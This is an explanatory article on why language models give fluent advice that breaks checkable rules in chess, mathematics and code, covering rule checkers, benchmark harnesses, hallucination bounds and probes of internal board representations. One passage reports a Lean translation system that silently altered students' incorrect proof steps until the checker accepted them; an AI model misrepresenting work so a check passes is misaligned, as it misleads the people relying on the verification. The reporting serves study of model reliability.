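# Language models that give confident advice in chess, mathematics and code while breaking the rules

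## What it means for advice to break a checkable rule

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers until it gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next. To answer a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one of the more likely tokens, appends it, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Further training makes the answers more helpful and more often correct. A *reasoning model* is a language model also trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers.

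Language models usually give advice in fluent, assured prose, and on most subjects it takes time, money or an expert to find out whether the advice is good. In chess, mathematics and programming, a program can check part of this immediately by testing whether the model's output obeys the field's rules. Such a program is called a *rule checker*. Examples include a chess library, a compiler (which translates source code into something a machine can run) and a proof checker.

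Advice has at least four properties that matter here: whether it is legal, meaning that it obeys the rules of its field; whether it is good, meaning that following it helps; whether the explanation that comes with it is true and relevant; and how confident its wording is. A language model's advice can have some of these properties without the others. People may not expect this, because the properties mostly occur together in a human teacher's advice. For example, someone who can explain a chess opening well rarely proposes an impossible move in it.

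### A constructed example

In a hypothetical example, a chess game begins 1.e4 e5 2.Nf3 Nc6 3.Bc4 Bc5. (Each entry gives a piece and the square it moves to, with N for knight, B for bishop, Q for queen and no letter for a pawn.) White asks an adviser for a move, and the adviser answers, "play Qh5, threatening mate on f7".

The advice copies the scholar's mate, an attack that most beginners meet in their first weeks. White puts a bishop on c4 and the queen on h5, where both attack the pawn on f7, which only Black's king defends. If Black overlooks the threat, the queen captures on f7 with checkmate. After 1.e4 e5 2.Bc4 Nc6, the move 3.Qh5 is legal and creates this threat.

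In the example, the queen would have to travel from d1 through e2, f3 and g4, but White's own knight stands on f3. Under Article 3.5 of the official Laws of Chess, published by the international chess federation (FIDE, 2022), a queen may not move over any intervening piece. The queen's only legal move in this position is to e2.

The advice is therefore illegal, and there is no need to ask whether it is good. The explanation after the comma is harder to classify, because a queen on h5 would threaten mate on f7, but nobody can legally play the move that puts it there. The tone gives no sign of the error. An adviser could make this mistake and still recite Article 3.5 correctly when asked, so it is useful to distinguish *stating a rule* from *using a rule*, which means producing outputs that obey it.

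A program finds the error without any understanding of attacks. It needs the position in written form, and the usual form is *FEN* (Forsyth–Edwards Notation), a single line of text. The example position looks like this:

```
r1bqk1nr/pppp1ppp/2n5/2b1p3/2B1P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQK2R w KQkq - 4 4
```

*Forsyth-Edwards Notation* (2023), a short guide for braille chess players, lists the string's six fields under "Italian game". The first field gives the pieces row by row from Black's side of the board to White's. Capital letters are White's pieces, small letters are Black's, and digits count empty squares. The remaining fields record whose turn it is, which castling moves are still available, whether a pawn has just advanced two squares (which matters for a special capture called *en passant*), how many half-moves have passed since the last capture or pawn move, and the move number. The queen's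 path is easy enough to read off the string by hand. The last row, `RNBQK2R`, puts the queen on the fourth square, d1. The row above it, `PPPP1PPP`, has a gap at e2. The row above that, `5N2`, has five empty squares and then a white knight on f3, which blocks the queen's path.

The python-chess manual page *Core* describes a library that does this automatically. Its `set_fen` function reads the string and sets up the board, and `parse_san` takes a move in ordinary notation and looks for a legal move that matches it. When the king is not in check, the library generates every move that fits how the pieces move, then discards those that would expose the mover's own king, as python-chess' *Source code for chess* shows. In the example, 33 moves remain. Qh5 is not among them, so the library returns an "illegal move" error.

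The library has separate errors for two other kinds of failure. One is for text it cannot read as a move, such as "bring the queen out towards the king". An answer from which no move or action can be read is a *format error*, as distinct from a readable move that is illegal. The other library error is for ambiguous moves. If White's d-pawn were on d3, either knight could go to d2, so "Nd2" alone would not specify which knight to move.

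The library cannot check the other properties. It would accept 4.Bxf7+, which gives up a bishop for a pawn, just as it would accept the best move. It would also accept 4.c3, a standard and sensible move, from an adviser who recommends it "because the pawn attacks the bishop on c5". That explanation is false, since a pawn on c3 attacks b4 and d4, but the library receives only the move.

Judging whether a move is good takes a chess engine, a program that searches ahead and scores positions. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) measure how much a move worsens the player's position in centipawns, or hundredths of the value of a pawn. By their rule of thumb, a move that loses under 10 centipawns is as good as the engine's own choice, and one that loses far more than 100 is a blunder. The measure is imperfect,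 as they point out, because nobody has solved chess, but whether a move is legal can be determined exactly.

### From answers to scores

A *harness* is the software between the model and the rule checker. It presents the task, reads the answer and may reject or correct it, and its design affects the results. The harness in *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin et al., 2025) offers the model three actions: look at the board, fetch a list of the legal moves, or make a move. For each move, the model gets up to ten exchanges with the harness, with up to three attempts at a valid action in each exchange. A model that runs out of either loses the game, and *LLM Chess* records that loss as a failure to follow instructions, separately from a loss by checkmate.

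Other arrangements punish illegal moves more harshly or more mildly, so "the model lost" can mean rather different things. Pleiss and colleagues ask for a single move and give an illegal one the same score as getting checkmated. Under FIDE's rules for over-the-board play, the arbiter restores the position and gives the opponent two extra minutes after a player's first illegal move, and in most cases declares the game lost after the second.

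The basic measure is the *illegal-move rate*, the share of proposed moves that the rules forbid in the given position. Interpreting it requires knowing how format errors, answers that the parser could not read, were counted. Pleiss and colleagues count them as illegal moves and also report them separately. For five of their six model configurations, format errors were under 1 percent of all answers. For Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning switched off, they were 14.4 percent. Averaged over the experiment's three equal-sized sets of positions, about 30 percent of that model's answers counted as illegal, so nearly half of its recorded illegal moves were format errors. An unreadable answer is still a failure for anyone who wanted a move, but it is a different failure from proposing a move that the rules forbid, such as moving a queen through a knight.

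Playing strength has its own scale, *Elo*, on which a difference in ratings predicts the expected score. If a player has rating $R$ and the opponent has rating $R_o$, the expected score per game (a win counts 1, a draw one half) is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_o - R)/400}}$$

Under the Elo system, players with equal ratings have an expected score of 0.5 per game, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 0.76. A language model's Elo rating alone is little evidence of whether it can tell which moves are legal. In the harness of Kolasani and colleagues, the model can fetch the legal moves before choosing, so it could earn a respectable rating even if it is poor at working them out unaided.

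### How much each checker covers

Chess is the tidiest case, and the other fields depart from it in different ways.

| Field | Example of a rule | What checks it | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | A queen may not jump over a piece | Chess library | The quality of the move; the explanation |
| Puzzles and games with written rules | No disk may rest on a smaller one | Program that simulates the puzzle | The quality of the plan; the simulator's reading of the rules |
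| Mathematics | Every step must follow from what came before | Proof checker, or a trained grader for ordinary prose | With a proof checker, whether the formal statement means what the author intended |
| Code | Types must match; imported packages must exist | Compiler, package registry, tests | Behaviour on inputs that no test covers |

A program can determine whether any chess move is legal in a short, known number of steps. Articles 3.1 to 3.9 of the Laws fully define a legal move, and the FEN line records everything those articles refer to, including history that a picture of the board would omit, such as whether the king has moved and so lost the right to castle. The library does have gaps, but they don't concern the legality of a single move. Its validity test does not show that a position could have arisen in a real game. The library also misses some dead draws, positions in which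 neither side can ever give checkmate, because it checks which pieces remain but not where they stand.

Advice about puzzles and invented games can be checked in much the same way, provided that somebody has translated the written rules correctly into a simulator. This takes a few lines of code for the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks between pegs one at a time. For a board game with a twelve-page rulebook, there is a real risk of errors in the translation.

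Most mathematical proofs are written in prose, and a trained person has to check them. The alternative is to write the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended theorem. In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) assembled 2,183 pairs of ordinary-language and Lean statements, each labelled for whether the meaning had changed between the two. The usual first filter, checking that the Lean statement is well formed, caught only 41.2 percent of the pairs whose meaning had changed.

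The gap also appears outside test sets. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, some of them with Lean code. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes, the blogger estimates that for around 38 of the 290 theorems with such code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) therefore treated the correctness of the statement and the validity of the proof separately when it certified a proof of the conjecture. Human experts had vetted the statement, and several independent programs checked the proof.

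A checker can even hide an error when a language model translates the work being checked. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that turns students' proof steps into Lean. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In a typical case, a student had left out a matrix transpose, so the dimensions no longer matched. Lean would not accept a faithful translation, so the system kept revising until it had a version that Lean accepted, silently correcting the student's mistake.

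Code has several partial checkers. A compiler catches malformed syntax and, in many languages, mismatched types. A package registry, the public catalogue programmers install shared software from, shows whether a recommended package exists. Tests run the program on chosen inputs and check the results. A function that calls every year divisible by four a leap year passes tests for 2023 and 2024 but is wrong about 1900. More tests can catch more errors of this kind but can't rule them all out, and no program can decide for every possible program whether it behaves as intended. A formal proof about a piece of software does cover all inputs, but *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) repeats a warning long familiar to engineers in that field that the proof guarantees only that the software meets its specification, and that mistakes in a specification can be as dangerous as bugs in the code.

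### Why researchers study advice in these fields

Checkable rules give exact verdicts, so a researcher can test thousands of answers without paying experts or settling disputes between them. Pleiss and colleagues describe checking legality in chess as "a fully specified, bounded procedure" and stress that the rules are identical in every position. A researcher can therefore change how familiar a position looks while the rules stay fixed. If violations rise as positions become less familiar, the difficulty of finding a *good* move cannot be the whole explanation, because finding a legal one needs no strategy.

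Pleiss and colleagues leave open whether their findings carry over to looser, more verbal subjects. An illegal move is also among the least dangerous kinds of bad advice, since a player who tries to make it will notice that it is illegal. Harmful advice is more likely to be the kind that passes the checker. The rate of rule-breaking is therefore best read as a lower bound on the rate of bad advice, because an unknown number of legal recommendations are bad too.

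The evidence comes from several kinds of research. Theorists and researchers who examine the inside of models have studied why a program that has read the rules can still break them. Benchmark builders have had models play whole games and counted the illegal moves, and experimenters have varied how familiar the positions are or given models the rules explicitly. Others have graded proofs, run generated code, looked up recommended packages, and compared models' explanations and stated confidence with the facts. Engineers have tested tools that block illegal outputs or send them back for another attempt. Experiments on people who receive the advice measure, among other things, overreliance, which means accepting wrong advice.

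## Why a text predictor can break rules it has read: theory and model internals

A language model's training text contains the Laws of Chess and many chess games. Training treats both the same way, by raising the probability of each next token in the text. It does not mark any sentence as a rule that later outputs must obey. A model can learn to play legal moves simply because they usually come next in game records.

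Game records are also poor evidence of which moves are legal. They never show a queen jumping over a knight, but they also leave out most legal blunders. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) note in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* that predicting the next token of well-played games gives a model no way to distinguish an illegal move from a legal but bad one.

### From judging moves to producing them

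*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model that is bad at judging whether an output is valid must also produce invalid outputs, whatever its network design. This would explain why illegal moves get noticeable probability.

Their argument uses a yes-or-no test. In chess terms, take one position and draw a candidate move. Half the time the candidate comes from the training games, so it is legal, and half the time it is an illegal move picked uniformly at random. The task is to tell which. The model's own probabilities can serve as the judge: call a move legal if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of illegal moves, and illegal otherwise. Write $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ (for "is it valid") for the share of candidates this judge gets wrong, and $\mathrm{err}$ for the probability that the model produces an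 illegal move. For a *base model*, one that has had only text-prediction training, Kalai and colleagues prove that

$$\mathrm{err} \;\geq\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}} \;-\; \frac{\max_c |V_c|}{\min_c |E_c|} \;-\; \delta$$

Here $c$ is the prompt (the game so far), $V_c$ is the set of legal moves after it and $E_c$ is the set of illegal ones. With many prompts, the judge's threshold uses the smallest $|E_c|$. The term $\delta$ measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model assigns to moves above the threshold and the total probability of those same moves in the training games. Kalai and colleagues argue that $\delta$ is small after ordinary training, because if it were large, simply rescaling the probabilities would improve the predictions, and training would normally have found that improvement.

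In a single position, the judge can make two kinds of mistake. If it accepts an illegal move, the model gives that move a probability above $1/|E|$, while the move makes up only $1/(2|E|)$ of the test. Each point of test error of this kind therefore corresponds to at least two points of illegal output. The judge can also reject legal moves that players do make. If the training games give the rejected moves a total probability $m$, half of $m$ counts as test error. By calibration, the model also gives about $m$ to all the moves below the threshold. Each legal move among them has a probability of at most $1/|E|$, so together they account for only a small part of $m$, at most $|V|/|E|$. The rest must belong to illegal moves.

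If a move is written as a start square and a different end square, there are 64 × 63 = 4,032 possible moves, ignoring promotion choices. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, put the usual number of legal moves at about 30, so the ratio of legal to illegal moves is 30/4,002, or 0.75 percent. If the judge is wrong on 2 percent of candidates and $\delta$ is half a percentage point, the model must play illegally at least 4 − 0.75 − 0.5 = 2.75 percent of the time. If the prompt set included one position with 100 legal moves, the ratio would rise to about 2.5 percent and the minimum error rate would fall to about 1 percent.

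The bound is weakest for the illegal moves that are hardest to recognize. Most of the 4,002 illegal moves are easy to reject because they start from an empty square or an opponent's piece, so a model could do very well on this test and still misjudge a *pinned* piece, one that may not move because it shields its own king. Restricting the test to a dozen tempting illegal moves doesn't help, because the ratio of legal to illegal moves becomes 30/12, or 2.5, which puts the lower bound far below zero. The inequality shows that a base model with an imperfect grasp of legality should be expected to make some illegal moves, but it doesn't predict how many a given model will make.

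It also leaves open why a model would judge badly. Kalai and Vempala had already given an answer for facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. The names of software packages seem similar, since no principle determines which plausible names somebody has registered. Chess legality is different, because a few pages of rules settle every case. Illegal moves more likely come from what Kalai and colleagues call a poor model, one that cannot represent the rule or has not learned it. Their example is a model that predicts the next word from only the last two. After "She lost it and was completely out of" or "He lost it and was completely out of", it must choose between "her mind" and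 "his mind", and it will be wrong at least half the time however much text it is trained on.

### Grading that favours a guess

The bound covers only calibrated base models. Kalai and colleagues note that a program can avoid all errors if it uses a calculator and a fixed list of answers and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. The inequality permits this because the program's $\delta$ is large. Developers train their base models further before release, and that training could in principle teach a model to abstain when it is unsure.

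Kalai and colleagues argue that models admit uncertainty too rarely because of how developers measure progress. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention. Of ten widely used benchmarks they examined, nine graded this way, and only one could give partial credit for admitting uncertainty. Chess tests can have the same flaw. Pleiss and colleagues count an answer without a readable move as an illegal move, so a model that says it has lost track of the position scores no better than one that breaks the rules.

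The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. At $t = 0.9$, a correct answer earns one point and a mistake loses nine. An answer that is right with probability $q$ then has an expected score of $q - 9(1-q)$, which is positive only when $q$ exceeds 0.9.

This proof concerns the best strategy for taking a test, and Kalai and colleagues did not measure how much of a model's confidence comes from that strategy. They reproduce OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, a model from 2023. Its stated probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well before reinforcement learning (further training by reward) and less well afterwards. That fits their account, but it would also fit a simpler one, in which the new training objective stops enforcing the match between probability and accuracy, whatever the benchmarks reward.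 Developers can supply the missing penalty for illegal output automatically by training against a rule checker.

### Following a game through a fixed number of layers

The model that confuses "her mind" with "his mind" fails because it has only two words to work from. A *transformer*, the network design behind most current language models, can use the whole game so far, but it is limited by the fixed number of layers its input passes through. Each layer works on all parts of the text at once, so a longer game adds text to process but no layers.

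That matters for *state tracking*, which means keeping an accurate record of a changing situation. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) illustrates the difficulty with a row of five balls and a list of swaps, such as 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 4 and 2. Finding where ball 5 ends up normally means carrying out the swaps in order, because each acts on the result of the one before.

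Complexity theorists sort problems by how deep a circuit must be to solve them. The class $\mathsf{TC}^0$ contains the problems that constant-depth circuits can solve when the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input length and gates can test whether at least $k$ of their inputs are on. Merrill and Sabharwal had shown earlier that a transformer with realistic numerical precision can solve only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ in a single pass. The swapping problem is complete for the class $\mathsf{NC}^1$, which contains $\mathsf{TC}^0$, so it is as hard as any problem in $\mathsf{NC}^1$. If the two classes differ, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the swapping problem in a single pass for lists of every length.

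Merrill and colleagues then translate the swapping problem into chess, with a black rook on a8 and black queens on b8, c8, d8 and e8. To exchange the pieces on a8 and c8, Black plays a8–a7, c8–c6, a7–c7, c6–a6, c7–c8 and a6–a8, while White moves a piece back and forth between a1 and b1. Every swap becomes a short run of moves like this, so a list of swaps becomes a game record. The moves are legal, apart from the rule that repeated positions lead to a draw. Working out from the record whether the rook is back on a8 solves a version of the swapping problem, so tracking a chess game is at least as hard.

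The proof depends on how the moves are written. Merrill and colleagues write each move as just two squares, so the reader has to remember which piece stands on the first. They note that ordinary chess notation, which names the piece, may make tracking easier. The proof also depends on the conjecture that $\mathsf{TC}^0 \neq \mathsf{NC}^1$, which most specialists believe but nobody has proved. Even if the conjecture is true, the theorem concerns move lists of unlimited length, so it does not rule out a network with dozens of layers tracking a 40-move game.

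Their experiments suggest that real networks run into the problem sooner than the theory requires. They trained several designs on sequences of permutations and recorded the smallest number of layers that reached 90 percent accuracy. A *recurrent* network, which carries a running summary from each token to the next, needed only one layer at every length. Transformers needed more layers as the sequences grew, even for one set of permutations that constant-depth circuits can handle, so there may be a suitable solution that training doesn't find.

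Writing out intermediate steps gets around the fixed depth. If a model writes down the full row of balls after every swap, each new row depends only on the previous row and one swap, which a fixed number of layers can easily handle. Every written token adds another pass through the network, so the amount of step-by-step computation grows with the length of the text. This also works in chess if the model writes out the board after each move, although a mistake in one board will carry over into all the later ones. Kalai and colleagues give a small example. When asked how many times the letter D occurs in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out letter by letter and found the one D.

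Walker and Lyons tested position tracking in chess directly in *Chess-World-Model* (May 2026). They trained networks on 10 million online games, with moves written as pairs of squares, to output the complete position after every move. A position counted as correct only if all 64 squares, the castling and en passant rights and the move counters were right. At about 3 and 8 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), recurrent designs clearly beat the transformer. At around 40 million, the gap nearly closed, and every design got at least 99.95 percent of positions right in human games it had not seen.

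On games of random legal moves, cut to the same lengths as the human games, the largest networks got between 96.6 and 99.0 percent right. Full-length random games are much longer, and on those the best network got only about 80 percent right. One design fell from 98.7 percent on the shortened games to 61.2 percent on the full ones. So a small transformer can learn to follow a chess game of normal length, whatever the theorem implies about games of unlimited length, and errors become more common in longer games and in positions unlike those in human play. However, these networks had an advantage over text predictors because they were given the correct position after every move during training.

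*Tracking World States with Language Models* (Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2025) tests whether general language models track a game by asking them for the position. The model gets a list of moves and must write the resulting position, which is scored by how closely its legal continuations match those of the true position. The paper treats success as strong evidence of tracking but failure as only weak evidence against it, because a model could track the game and still write the position incorrectly.

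### Small error rates over a whole game

Even a low error rate per move can lead to illegal moves in a large share of games. If each move is legal with probability $p$, and errors are independent, the chance of $n$ legal moves in a row is $p^n$. A model whose moves are legal 99 percent of the time would make 40 moves without an illegal one in about 67 percent of games ($0.99^{40} \approx 0.67$). At 99.9 percent, the figure is about 96 percent. The same arithmetic applies to a 40-step proof, where a single invalid step breaks the argument.

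Independence means that a slip on one move does not change the chance of a slip on another. The risk can still vary from move to move, and spreading it unevenly within a game changes little. With no risk in 20 memorised opening moves and a 2 percent risk on each of the next 20, the share of clean games is $0.98^{20}$, which is again about 67 percent. Differences between games matter much more. Suppose a model never slips in four games out of five and slips on 5 percent of its moves in the fifth. On average, 99 percent of its moves are still legal, but about 83 percent of its games are clean.

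There is some evidence that language models' slips cluster like this. In *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave language models records of rock-paper-scissors matches and asked them to work out how each player chose, then continue the match for 1,000 rounds. Some players followed a fixed rule in which the opponent's last choice determined their own next choice. If slips were independent, the share of continuations that had not yet broken the rule should have kept shrinking towards zero. Instead, it fell slightly at the start and then levelled off for the stronger models, and was nearly flat for the weaker ones. Most continuations either broke the rule early or followed it to the end.

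The result could well be different in chess, because a rock-paper-scissors rule of this kind requires remembering only one round, while a chess position builds up over the whole game. Balogh and Jelasity found that many of their chess networks became unreliable quite suddenly once a game ran past 150 moves, the length of the longest games in the training data. The 67 percent is best used as a reference point for counts from real games.

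### Reading a board out of a network

The theory does not settle what happens inside a network that usually plays legally. To find out, researchers have trained networks only on game records, from which a simple program can compute the true position at any point.

In 2021, Toshniwal and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts chess moves keeps track of the board. They wrote each move as a pair of squares, so they could give the network a game and the first square of the next move, then see which second squares it predicted. If it predicted diagonal moves from a square that held a bishop, it had in effect kept track of the bishop. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) say that the network predicted legal moves with high accuracy and seemed to track the board, but that nobody had looked for a representation of the board inside it.

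Li and colleagues investigated this using the simpler game of Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The network, *Othello-GPT*, received only the sequence of tiles played, encoded as 60 arbitrary tokens, with no information about which tiles are neighbours. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93.29 percent before training. Memorised games cannot explain this, because the rate was still only 0.02 percent when Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data.

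To find the board, they used a *probe*, a small separate classifier, and left the network itself unchanged. After each move, every layer of the network holds 512 numbers, called activations. From one layer's activations, the probe predicts whether each tile is black, white or empty. They trained the probe on activations paired with true boards, then tested it on pairs it had not seen. At the best layer, it got 1.7 percent of tiles wrong. The same kind of probe got about 26 percent wrong on an untrained network, so most of the board information came from training.

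That probe was a small neural network, and a simpler *linear* probe, which only computes weighted sums, got at least 20 percent of tiles wrong. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found the reason in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). Othello-GPT represents discs as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, and a linear probe works well with those labels. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu, in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), could read the board even from a network with a single layer. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the test with seven families of models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, and reported further support for the hypothesis. Karvonen applied the method to chess in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing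 Language Models* (2024). He argued from probes and from the moves themselves that a network trained on game records forms a consistent picture of the board, and he also looked for an internal estimate of the players' skill.

A successful probe shows that the activations encode the board, but not that the network uses it to choose moves. Li and colleagues tested whether it does by changing the encoded board. Partway through the network's computation, they adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one tile changed, for instance from white to black. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer because the network otherwise partly restored the original tile. They then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Without the adjustment, the predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors per case, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves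 missed. With it, the average was 0.12. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game can produce, with an average of 0.06 errors. These results are good evidence that Othello-GPT's moves depend on its internal board.

### One coherent board or many local heuristics

Even so, the internal board might be unreliable in ways that ordinary play rarely exposes. Vafa, Chen and colleagues devised tests for this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024). If two move sequences lead to the same situation, a network with a coherent picture of the game should allow the same continuations after both. For example, 1.d4 d5 2.Nf3 Nf6 and 1.Nf3 Nf6 2.d4 d5 reach the same chess position. If two sequences lead to different situations, the network should allow some continuation after one that it doesn't allow after the other. Two games can leave every piece on the same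 square, but if White's king has moved out and back in only one of them, White may still be able to castle in the other.

Vafa and colleagues trained one of their networks on random routes through a street map, then tested whether it treated routes to the same intersection alike. It scored 100 percent when they compared single next steps but 50 percent when they compared longer continuations, which shows that looking only at the next step makes the test too easy. In Othello, the network trained on random games passed their tests, but the one trained on championship games did not.

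The amount of training data seems to have mattered more than the quality of the play. Li and colleagues' network trained on championship games broke the rules on 5.17 percent of predictions, far more often than their network trained on random games. But it had only about 140,000 games to learn from, against 20 million random ones, so the difference is weak evidence that expert games teach habits rather than rules. Balogh and Jelasity's chess networks allow a fairer comparison. With 500,000 training games, whether random or well played, between 94.65 and 96.71 percent of predicted moves were legal. With 8 million or more games of either kind, at least 99.75 percent were legal.

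Networks with high averages can still have weaknesses, as Balogh and Jelasity showed by playing against 24 networks they had trained using six sets of games and four training methods. Their strongest opponent played White, always legally, and chose whichever move gave an illegal reply the highest probability. It forced illegal moves from all 24 networks in at least some games, and from most of them in nearly all games. The most resistant networks were trained to predict the next token of 16 million human games. One of these made an illegal move in just under 40 percent of games that began with openings from its training data, 67 percent of games after 20 random opening moves, and 86 percent after 60. Ordinary opponents don't play this way, so the percentages are a poor guide to everyday use, but they do show that the networks had not learned the rules in full generality.

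These results fit a rival explanation, that the network has many local heuristics and no single representation of the board. One heuristic for Othello might be that a disc on C3 still has its original colour if nobody has since played nearby. Thousands of these heuristics together would give the right board in most games but fail in unusual ones. Balogh and Jelasity cite a 2024 post, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, in which Karvonen and three others found that the network's representation of the game was fragmented. The sudden breakdown after 150 moves also supports this explanation, because the rules of chess don't change as a game gets longer.

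Balogh and Jelasity also doubt that the board their probes decode has much influence on the moves. When they attacked one of the networks trained on human games by trying to induce errors in its probe, only 19 percent of the resulting illegal moves would have been legal on the board that the probe decoded. The network predicted the rest even though they were illegal on that board too. Training a network to output the board alongside its moves made almost no difference to how well it resisted attack.

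This need not contradict Li and colleagues' result, because the two experiments examined different layers. Balogh and Jelasity read the board from the last layer, where the network has mostly finished computing its move, while Li and colleagues intervened from the middle layers onwards. The network could well use a board to compute its move in the middle layers and retain only traces of it in the last. The heuristic reading is also compatible with a real internal board, if the network uses the heuristics to work out the board from the moves. But the success of the edits that produced impossible boards would be hard to explain with heuristics, since no sequence of past moves leads to those boards.

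Giving a network the current position tests whether it can apply the rules when it doesn't have to track the game. Mészáros and colleagues trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to choose a move from a position written in FEN, a one-line text format. They removed from its training data every position that can arise only through pawn promotion, such as one with three white queens. On familiar kinds of position, all of its moves were legal. On most unfamiliar kinds, including shuffled starting positions, over 96 percent were legal, and on extreme boards with up to 15 white knights, 90.2 percent were. In a set of 1,000 unfamiliar puzzles, it made four illegal moves, all with pinned pieces. Transformers can evidently learn the rules of movement well enough to apply them to strange boards, which suggests that much of the trouble in networks trained on move lists comes from losing track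 of the position. That doesn't explain the errors with pinned pieces, because the network was given the board and had to work out what moving a piece would expose.

The networks in these experiments never read a rulebook, whereas general language models have read many. Wang and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors experiment gives some idea how much that helps. In one variant, the models were given the true history before every round and had to predict only the next choice, so earlier mistakes could not mislead them. When GPT-5-mini had correctly identified the player, 70.0 percent of its predictions were right. The non-reasoning version of DeepSeek's model was right 66.7 percent of the time and the reasoning version 97.2 percent, under rules that required them to look back only one round.

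## Illegal moves in full games of chess

Networks trained only on game records are built for research, but most people who ask a machine for chess advice ask a general chatbot. The early chatbots played badly. Soon after its release in late 2022, ChatGPT made elementary blunders and illegal moves against Stockfish, a leading chess engine, according to an August 2025 article in The Spectator.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model from 2023, played far better than newer chat models in tests by Mathieu Acher, Nicholas Carlini and the blogger Dynomight in 2023 and 2024. Kolasani and colleagues caution that such findings often come from a handful of models and favourable prompts, such as a game record that the model only has to continue. That prompt suits GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI offered for continuing text rather than for conversation.

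However, it was still the best non-reasoning model in mid-November 2026 on *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a public leaderboard where language models play each other and a few chess programs. It had a rating of 1643 after 118 games, and 99.6 percent of its moves were legal at the first attempt. GPT-4 had a rating of 6 and a legal rate of 86.9 percent. GPT-3.5-turbo, the chat model from the same family, had a rating of −500 and a legal rate of 47.8 percent. A program that picks legal moves at random has a fixed rating of 400. The two chat models could fall below it because repeated illegal moves lose the game, and the random program never makes an illegal move.

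OpenAI may have put more chess games into this model's training text, or chat training may have weakened a skill the other models once had. The ratings fit either explanation.

Chat models of that period often broke the rules even when they were given the position. In a public test from March 2024, each model received the same 1,000 chess puzzles as FEN strings. GPT-4 Turbo gave an illegal move on 16.3 percent of them, GPT-4 on 18.3 percent, Claude 3 Opus on 46.4 percent and the open model Mixtral on 83.2 percent. The results do not list format errors separately. Gemini 1.5 Pro has no score because no wording of the prompt got it to answer with just a move.

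### Thirty games against a random mover

*LLM CHESS* tests whether models can finish a game. In its first phase, each model plays 30 games as Black against a program that plays random legal moves. A game stops after 100 moves by each side. Each turn starts a new conversation that leaves out the earlier moves, and the model must write its move as a start square and an end square, such as e7e5. It can ask for the board or the list of legal moves before it moves, and it loses if it runs out of attempts.

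Kolasani and colleagues report that non-reasoning models won an average of 0.7 percent of their games against an opponent a beginner should be able to beat, and lost 71.9 percent by failing to follow instructions. Reasoning models won 45.4 percent and lost 24.4 percent for the same reason.

The two published average failure rates can be reproduced only by including 35 models that each lost all 30 of their games by failing to follow instructions. An appendix wrongly describes the averages as covering the 44 models that scored above zero. In the full results, the 29 non-reasoning models among those 44 lost about 41 percent of their games this way, and the 15 reasoning models about 9 percent. The failures were therefore concentrated in models that could hardly play at all, many of them small. Several large non-reasoning models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, never lost a game this way.

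The non-reasoning models rarely won. GPT-4 played 33 games, and 30 of them reached the move limit with no winner. Qwen2.5-Max, the highest-scoring non-reasoning model over the first 30 games, drew 29 and was checkmated by the random mover in the other. With a list of legal moves available, these models could keep making legal moves almost indefinitely without getting closer to checkmate. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, at medium effort, won every game.

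### Illegal moves and unreadable answers

A model can lose by "failure to follow instructions" through format errors as well as illegal moves. In an analysis of 76 models, Kolasani and colleagues counted about 75 illegal moves and 123 wrong actions per 1,000 moves, so illegal moves made up only 37.9 percent of the mistakes. A wrong action is a format error in which the harness can't find any of the three permitted actions in the model's reply.

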